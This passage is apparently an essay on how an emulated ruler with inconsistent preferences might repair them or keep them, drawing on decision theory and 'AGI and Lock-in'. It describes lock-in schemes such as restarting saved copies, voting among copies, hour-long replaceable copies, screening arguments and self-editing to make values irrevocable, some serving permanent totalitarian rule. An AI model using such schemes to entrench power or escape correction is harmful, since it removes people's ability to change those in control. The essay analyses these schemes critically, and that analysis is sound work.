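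### Copies that favour themselves

Each copy of the ruler can want power for itself and still have coherent preferences, so this partiality looks inconsistent only if one treats the copies as a single agent. Before being copied, the ruler might be content for two copies to share power equally, but afterwards each copy might prefer to rule alone.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what a group must do to be coherent. Suppose every member satisfies the axioms, the group does too, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For two copies with utilities u₁ and u₂, the group would maximise:

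w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

If the copies were similar and had equal weights, the group would not care which of them held the throne or whether a coin toss decided it. Diamond used such a lottery to object to Harsanyi's theorem.

To act as this group requires, each copy would have to stop giving special importance to its own life. It would also have to treat its own spouse as no more important than another copy's, even if it met its spouse after the copying. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the copies could still fight over them.

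The copies could instead keep their partiality and make an agreement about power. The original ruler would be well placed to write it before the copying, when it would not know which copy it would become, or might expect to become both. The agreement would limit what each copy did without changing what it wanted, but the copies would still need a way to enforce it.

### Describing outcomes in more detail

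Fairness, promises and prohibitions can all be defended by including more in the description of an outcome. John Broome gives the most careful version of this defence in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Like Gustafsson, he treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. A fair result and an unfair one meet this condition.

Without some such limit, the defence is too powerful. Suppose the ruler chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and says that the alternatives matter. "A when B was available" and "A when C was available" are then different outcomes. The three choices involve six different outcomes, so they contain no cycle. They fit a utility function that assigns 1 to each outcome the ruler chose and 0 to each one it rejected.

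The same trick works for any series of choices if each description includes the date. Even a ruler that governed by rolling dice would count as coherent and never have inconsistencies to repair, but its subjects could not use its utility function to predict its next decision.

To apply Broome's limit, someone has to decide that the ruler may care about fairness but not about whether a decision falls on a Tuesday, and the four axioms do not determine which differences count. Infante and colleagues quote the economist Michael Bacharach, who wrote that in decision theory "there are no unproblematically given 'same things'". Whether Joe's preferences for cake and fruit are inconsistent depends on whether "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" are the same option.

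Detailed descriptions also create comparisons that no one could face. Expected utility theory assumes that an agent can compare any outcome with any lottery over outcomes. If one outcome is "Ann gets the medicine after a fair toss", the ruler must therefore have a preference about getting this outcome for certain. But if Ann is certain to get the medicine, no fair toss has taken place. Broome acknowledges the difficulty but thinks people can still have preferences in such comparisons. Others may take it as a sign that the theory no longer fits the choices it is meant to describe.

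One way to test a more detailed description of the ruler's preferences is to see whether it helps predict other choices. A ruler that values fair procedures should be willing to give something up for lotteries in housing and military service as well as in medicine. If it cares about fairness only when someone points out an inconsistency, the added detail is an excuse. This test is less useful for a one-off commitment, such as a promise never to invade a particular neighbour.

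### Who would choose the repair

A ruler that still wanted to repair its preferences would need a standard for choosing among possible repairs. A popular proposal is that it should want whatever an ideal version of itself would want, perhaps one that knew all the facts and had thought for as long as necessary. Joe Carlsmith has described this as his best guess about the nature of value, but he has serious doubts about it.

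One of his examples is a traveller who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. He supposes that if she thought about how much money these preferences could cost her, she would rank New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third. But she would avoid the losses equally well by ranking either of the other cities first. If her ideal self would choose New York, it must have some other reason, and calling that self "ideal" does not explain what the reason is.

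Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light in tiny machines, and says that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It can't explain why to the present Carlsmith, though he would agree if he went through the same improvements. He sees no clear way to tell whether the being has understood something precious or has become alien to him.

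Less exotic changes have the same problem. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who wants to know what her ideal self would value has to decide whether her ideal self has read the book. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves have authority over us only if we choose to give it to them.

An emulated ruler could give ten copies of itself different books and advisers, let each reflect for a thousand years, and compare their conclusions. If they all agreed, that would be some evidence of what the ruler cared about most deeply, unless they had all made the same mistake. If they disagreed, the original ruler would have to choose among their conclusions using the inconsistent preferences it had hoped to resolve.

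The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of the idea for humanity as a whole. Under *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* specifies that the AI would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people shared them. For example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to become paperclips. Yudkowsky does not assume that all the wishes will be coherent. Where they diverge, he wants the AI to keep acceptable options open instead of deciding by itself.

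A ruler could act where its idealised copies agreed and leave its other preferences alone. It would give up fewer commitments than if it forced all its preferences into one ranking. But some decisions can't wait. If the ruler delayed deciding what to do with the captured rebels, it would be keeping them in prison in the meantime, which is one of the options in dispute.

The order of extrapolating the ruler's preferences and making them coherent may also matter. A commenter on the forum post *CEV* argues that the further one extrapolates people's wishes, the harder it becomes to make them coherent, and recommends making them coherent first. For a single ruler, this would helpfully produce a definite answer. But the ruler would choose its ranking when it knew least, and would then judge everything it learned by that ranking.

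All these proposals are easier to accept if the ruler already has consistent values beneath its inconsistent choices. Infante and colleagues doubt that people in general have such values. They criticise preference purification, a common practice in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They think economists who do this picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

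We can't tell from inconsistent choices what such an inner agent would want. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, some students received a coffee mug and then said how much they would sell it for. Others chose between a mug and money. The typical value was $7.12 for the first group and $3.12 for the second. Having just received a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show which value is the mistake.

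Infante and colleagues make the same objection to Savage's solution to the Allais problem. They argue that when Savage used a third, simpler choice to decide between his first two, he added another preference to the conflict and let it settle the matter. They see nothing wrong with that, but they don't think it shows that his answer was uniquely correct.

They accept that some choices are plain mistakes. If two companies sell identical electricity, someone who picks the more expensive tariff has presumably misread it. A ruler would make such mistakes too, and would lose nothing it valued by correcting them. The commitments described above are different because they can't be checked against an objective measure like price.

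In reply to the critique, *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification does not need an inner agent if rationality is structural (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural (how she reasons). That may save economists from a strange picture of the mind, but it does not help the ruler choose a repair, since the orders A, B, C and B, C, A fit together equally well. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification was one of the main targets, also replied. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *On the Econ within* that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. Hausman does not think that sound reasoning must lead to complete preferences.

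Infante and colleagues do not object to a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor who has to decide for a patient might adjust the patient's inconsistent answers until they fit expected utility theory, without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted. They compare this to a study of unemployment that needs a single home address for everyone. The researchers must assign one to people who have two homes or none, but nobody would say they had discovered where those people truly lived. A ruler that made its values coherent might be doing the same to itself, except that it would then live by the result.

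An emulation would at least let people look for the inner agent. Some economists identify it with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists call System 2, and blame errors on the fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues point out that System 2 evolved later and may mainly support decisions that System 1 is already making, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to have a full set of preferences of its own. If engineers switched off System 1 in a copy of the ruler, the remaining System 2 might be unable to choose between cake and fruit.

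## How a ruler could stay inconsistent and still hold power

A ruler that found no acceptable way to make its preferences consistent might leave them as they were. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write in *AGI and Lock-in* that values which would "prove to be incoherent upon philosophical reflection" might remain stable if the institution that held them prevented philosophical progress.

A ruler's values can stay stable while its policies keep changing. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that a society can settle into a pattern of continual change, such as boom and bust. A ruler that moved its capital between the same three cities for a million years would be another example.

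Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask whether an institution could prevent value drift, and they describe several ways to keep values fixed. They don't discuss preference cycles or gaps, so we can only infer how their methods would work on an inconsistent ruler.

### Restarting from a saved state

For each new or important decision, the institution starts a new mind from the same file, which contains the original values. This mind has had no earlier chance to drift, and the institution tells it only what it needs to know to judge the case. Forethought suggests using restarts to check on AI systems that have changed through learning, and compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

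Restarting a ruler from the same saved copy would remove some of the ruler's inconsistencies. The student's advisor preferred whichever meeting place was nearest, so she ranked the places differently on each day of the week. If technicians had saved her on a Monday, she would have Monday's ranking every time they started her.

A preference cycle that was present when the technicians saved the file would return at every restart. The error correction that protected the file from damage would preserve the cycle too. Restarting would not remove the ruler's impatience either. A ruler that prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow would still take the $100 whenever it was available immediately, because the preference depends on the delay and not on any change in the ruler that a restart could undo.

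If officials started a fresh copy of the ruler for each decision, the ruler would also lose its best chance of noticing that its preferences are inconsistent. Suppose it prefers capital A to B, B to C and C to A, and the capital is now A. Officials start a copy and ask whether to move the capital to C, and it says yes. A year later another copy moves it from C to B, and the year after that a third copy moves it back to A. Each copy makes one change that it considers an improvement, and none remembers the earlier moves or what they cost.

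An adviser who wanted to exploit a saved ruler could keep a list of the wordings that had worked. The list would never go out of date, because the ruler would not grow older and learn from its mistakes as most people do.

### What the ruler would have to write down

A ruler whose preferences have gaps but no cycles can protect itself by never choosing something worse than an option it has turned down. But a restarted ruler doesn't know what it has turned down. On Monday it may give up a plan to restore the whole forest in exchange for the cathedral. On Tuesday a fresh copy, which cannot rank the cathedral against a slightly smaller forest, may give up the cathedral for the smaller forest. Neither copy has acted against its preferences, but the ruler ends up with less forest than it gave up on Monday.

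The obvious remedy is for officials to list every option the ruler refused and check new options against the list. If it had 10,000 entries, they could start 10,000 copies of the ruler and ask each one whether it preferred its assigned entry to the new option. This would restore the protection, but the ruler would depend on whoever kept the list. If someone deleted the entry for the whole forest, the smaller forest would become acceptable again, and no copy would remember enough to object.

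The ruler also needs records to be fair and keep its promises, because it can consider how an outcome came about only if somebody tells it the history. Suppose Ann beats Bob in a coin toss for the only dose of a medicine. If officials restart the ruler before it hands over the dose and don't mention the toss, the fresh copy will see two equally sick patients and want to toss a coin. It also won't know that it promised a province independence.

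### Votes among copies

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes removing effectively random drift by asking many systems with slightly different backgrounds and following the majority. This works well when their mistakes are independent. If each system answers a question wrongly 10% of the time, a majority of three will be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

A vote would have the opposite effect on a real cycle. Suppose again that 90% of the ruler's copies choose A over B, 70% choose B over C and 55% choose C over A. If officials put each question to one copy, and the copies answer independently, the probability that the three answers form this cycle is:

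0.9 × 0.7 × 0.55 ≈ 0.35

If 1,001 copies vote on each question instead, the cycle appears about 99.9% of the time. Voting removes the random variation that would often have hidden the inconsistency.

Voting also does little to correct mistakes the copies share. If a misleading summary would persuade the ruler, it would probably persuade most of the copies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest giving each copy a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies could advise on what to tell further copies, and then compare their conclusions. The three writers expect this to make the verdict much less arbitrary, though perhaps still somewhat so.

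### Drift or original inconsistency

The institution could also compare copies to detect drift. *AGI and Lock-in* gives three grounds for suspicion. First, a copy that has learned a great deal may contradict something the original said clearly. Second, a less informed copy may hear a fair summary of the better-informed copy's reasoning and be confident that the better-informed copy has broken a rule the original never wanted broken. Third, a copy's verdict may depend on the order in which it heard the arguments, or on something else that the copies themselves think should be irrelevant.

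An inconsistent human ruler would give officials this last ground for suspicion from the first day. If wording divided the ruler's copies as sharply as it divided the participants in Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, officials who gave each description to half of the copies would find a gap of 50 percentage points in the share choosing the certain option, even though every copy had come from the same file an hour before. Offering the capital cities two at a time would cause a similar false alarm, because the winner would depend on which pair came first.

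Testers could allow for this by measuring how inconsistent the ruler was when they saved the emulation. If the gap was 50 points then and still 50 points a thousand years later, in copies that had learned a lot since, the testers would have no evidence of drift. A gap of 80 points would be more worrying. But they could take the first measurement only for questions they had thought of, and the institution would most need a fresh copy for questions nobody had foreseen.

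If the copies could not resolve their disagreement, a cautious institution could choose an option that was worse than the best but clearly not catastrophic. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offer this as a last resort. A human ruler might need it so often that whoever chose the safe option would make much of the policy.

One version of the safe option would be to change nothing when the copies disagreed. The capital would then stay where it was, as long as officials always presented all three cities, in different orders to different copies. The ruler would still have cyclic preferences but would no longer pay for repeated moves. The drawback is that a city would remain the capital permanently just because it was the capital when the rule began.

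### Copies that last an hour

Shulman, one of the three writers, had described a related scheme earlier in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which considers groups of emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Testers would put copies of a saved emulation through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect their software, to learn what they were loyal to. Copies of an approved emulation would then work for a short time before fresh copies replaced them, which would prevent "ideological drift".

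Shulman thinks such copies could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force, perhaps with one copy for every other resident. They could enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime.

The scheme requires emulations that accept their own deletion. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a night of drinking, but a person who had fought for unrivalled power might find it harder to accept.

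Forethought gives the example of Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with his copies. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely. If the ruler were inconsistent, all his officials would be inconsistent in the same ways, and a briefing that misled him would probably also mislead the officials meant to check it.

If every copy lasted an hour, somebody else would have to start the next one, choose its questions and keep the records, and that person would hold much of the ruler's power. A long-lived copy of the ruler could do this work instead, but its values could drift. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a compromise in which less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones and block anything catastrophic. That would keep power among the ruler's copies, but the supervisors would have to judge decisions they knew little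 about.

The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a society of emulations, criticised Shulman's proposal in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks relying on short-lived copies of a single mind could greatly reduce innovation. One copy might become an expert on farming and another on law, but there may be no easy way to merge them into a mind that knows both.

Hanson also doubts that a large mind's values are easy to separate from the rest of it, so finding and removing differences between copies might take a lot of effort. He observes that teams and firms share values much more than nations do. Even agents with identical values can coordinate badly, and he thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits of coordination with less effort.

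Much of this reply is about whether competition would make Shulman's groups dominant. A ruler without rivals does not have to compete and might accept slow innovation in order to stay the same. The difficulty of merging copies is more serious. A fresh copy of the ruler could get the farming expert's knowledge only through a summary, and an inconsistent ruler's decision might depend on how that summary was worded.

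### Keeping arguments away from the ruler

If a particular argument kept changing the copies' values, the institution could build limited AI systems to recognise it and keep it from the copies. To avoid hearing the argument themselves, supervisors could watch for changes in the relevant part of a copy's mind. A more extreme institution could stop all reasoning that might cause drift. It could even stop technological and social change, so that the original values settled every case that arose. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hope few institutions would refuse to do philosophy.

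Such a ban could preserve incoherent values because people can hold inconsistent judgements for years without comparing them. A ruler that held every judgement in the cycle from torture to headache would have to give one up only if it considered them all together and wanted to be consistent.

But banning the discussion would not stop the waste. The ruler would keep moving the capital because its preferences formed a cycle, whether or not anyone had pointed this out. To stop the moves, officials would also have to restrict the ruler's choices.

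The ban might also be unnecessary, since many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left their conflicts unresolved even after seeing them. A ruler that wanted more certainty could edit its own mind. Forethought imagines a religious zealot who edits himself so that no evidence can change his faith, and a political extremist who proves his loyalty by making it irrevocable. A ruler that regarded each preference in a cycle as a matter of principle could fix them all in the same way, and could then listen to any argument without changing its mind.

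### What the subjects would lose

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that human values are always incomplete, meaning that people can never specify everything they want, not that they can't rank two options. An AI system built in 2026 might give too little weight to digital minds, and if people recognised the mistake by 2050, the system might be too entrenched to change. A ruler restored from a 2026 file would make the same mistake, and if the ruler had also halted moral inquiry, its subjects might never discover it.

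Their own values could change in the meantime. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how norms develop in a population that often uses AI, and highlights the risk of value lock-in when the AI's alignment does not adapt. A ruler that always restarted from the same file would be an extreme case of not adapting.

A restarted ruler would also handle new situations poorly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks readers to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Officials would face a similar task if they restarted a ruler from 2100 in the year 5000. The ruler would need a long briefing, which would give the briefing's writer more influence and the ruler more chances to change its mind while reading. Restarting would therefore preserve the ruler's judgement best when little had changed.

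Complete stagnation would avoid these briefings, but a civilisation that stopped developing technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. This is a distant worry, since complex life probably has one or two billion years left on Earth.

Policy reversals would hurt people much sooner. Nobody could safely buy a house in the new capital if the next copy of the ruler might move the court again without remembering why the court had come there. The copies might suffer too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems.

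### Whether the ruler would want to reflect

A ruler might reject all these measures because it wanted to examine its values. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goals they could not change later. It also says that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy might end up behaving similarly, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. In that case, only an institution that refused some kinds of inquiry could keep whatever values it started with.

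According to *Convergence and Compromise*, a surprising number of early readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was truly valuable and pursuing it. The ruler would have AI advisers that reasoned about ethics better than any human. It could also run billions of simulations of itself, each reflecting for millions of years. Some moral disagreements come from mistakes that are obvious once pointed out, and advisers could quickly remove inconsistencies of that sort.

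Suppressing reflection could also be difficult. Few people would miss the argument about torture and headaches if a ruler banned it, but the question of who should get the last dose of medicine could come up in any hospital. A ruler that kept its memories would also have centuries to wonder why its court kept moving.

Forethought doubts that most people would act on the conclusions of ethical reflection. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. Someone may buy a partner a birthday present even while suspecting that, after years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money differently. People may also avoid learning moral truths that would move them to act against their own interests. Those who do want to idealise their values must decide how to resolve the inconsistencies, "if they even choose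 to prioritize consistency at all".

Power could make reflection less likely. *Persistent Path-Dependence* notes that moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views to opponents in open debate, which a dictator can avoid, and that a future dictator could design subjects who approved of the regime. A ruler of the whole world would also have no foreign societies to compare with their own. Bryan Caplan has argued that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

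None of this is direct evidence about an emulated ruler, and much would depend on the person, who might be curious enough to reflect for centuries or too frightened to start. Reflection also need not lead to coherence, since a ruler could examine its conflicting commitments and decide to keep them all.

The ruler might never deliberately decide whether to become consistent. Forethought describes how a government that is secure for ten years could use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure another forty. If the periods keep doubling, the first seven add up to 1,270 years. In each period the ruler would have to deal with threats to its power, but it could put off the question of its own consistency until the next.
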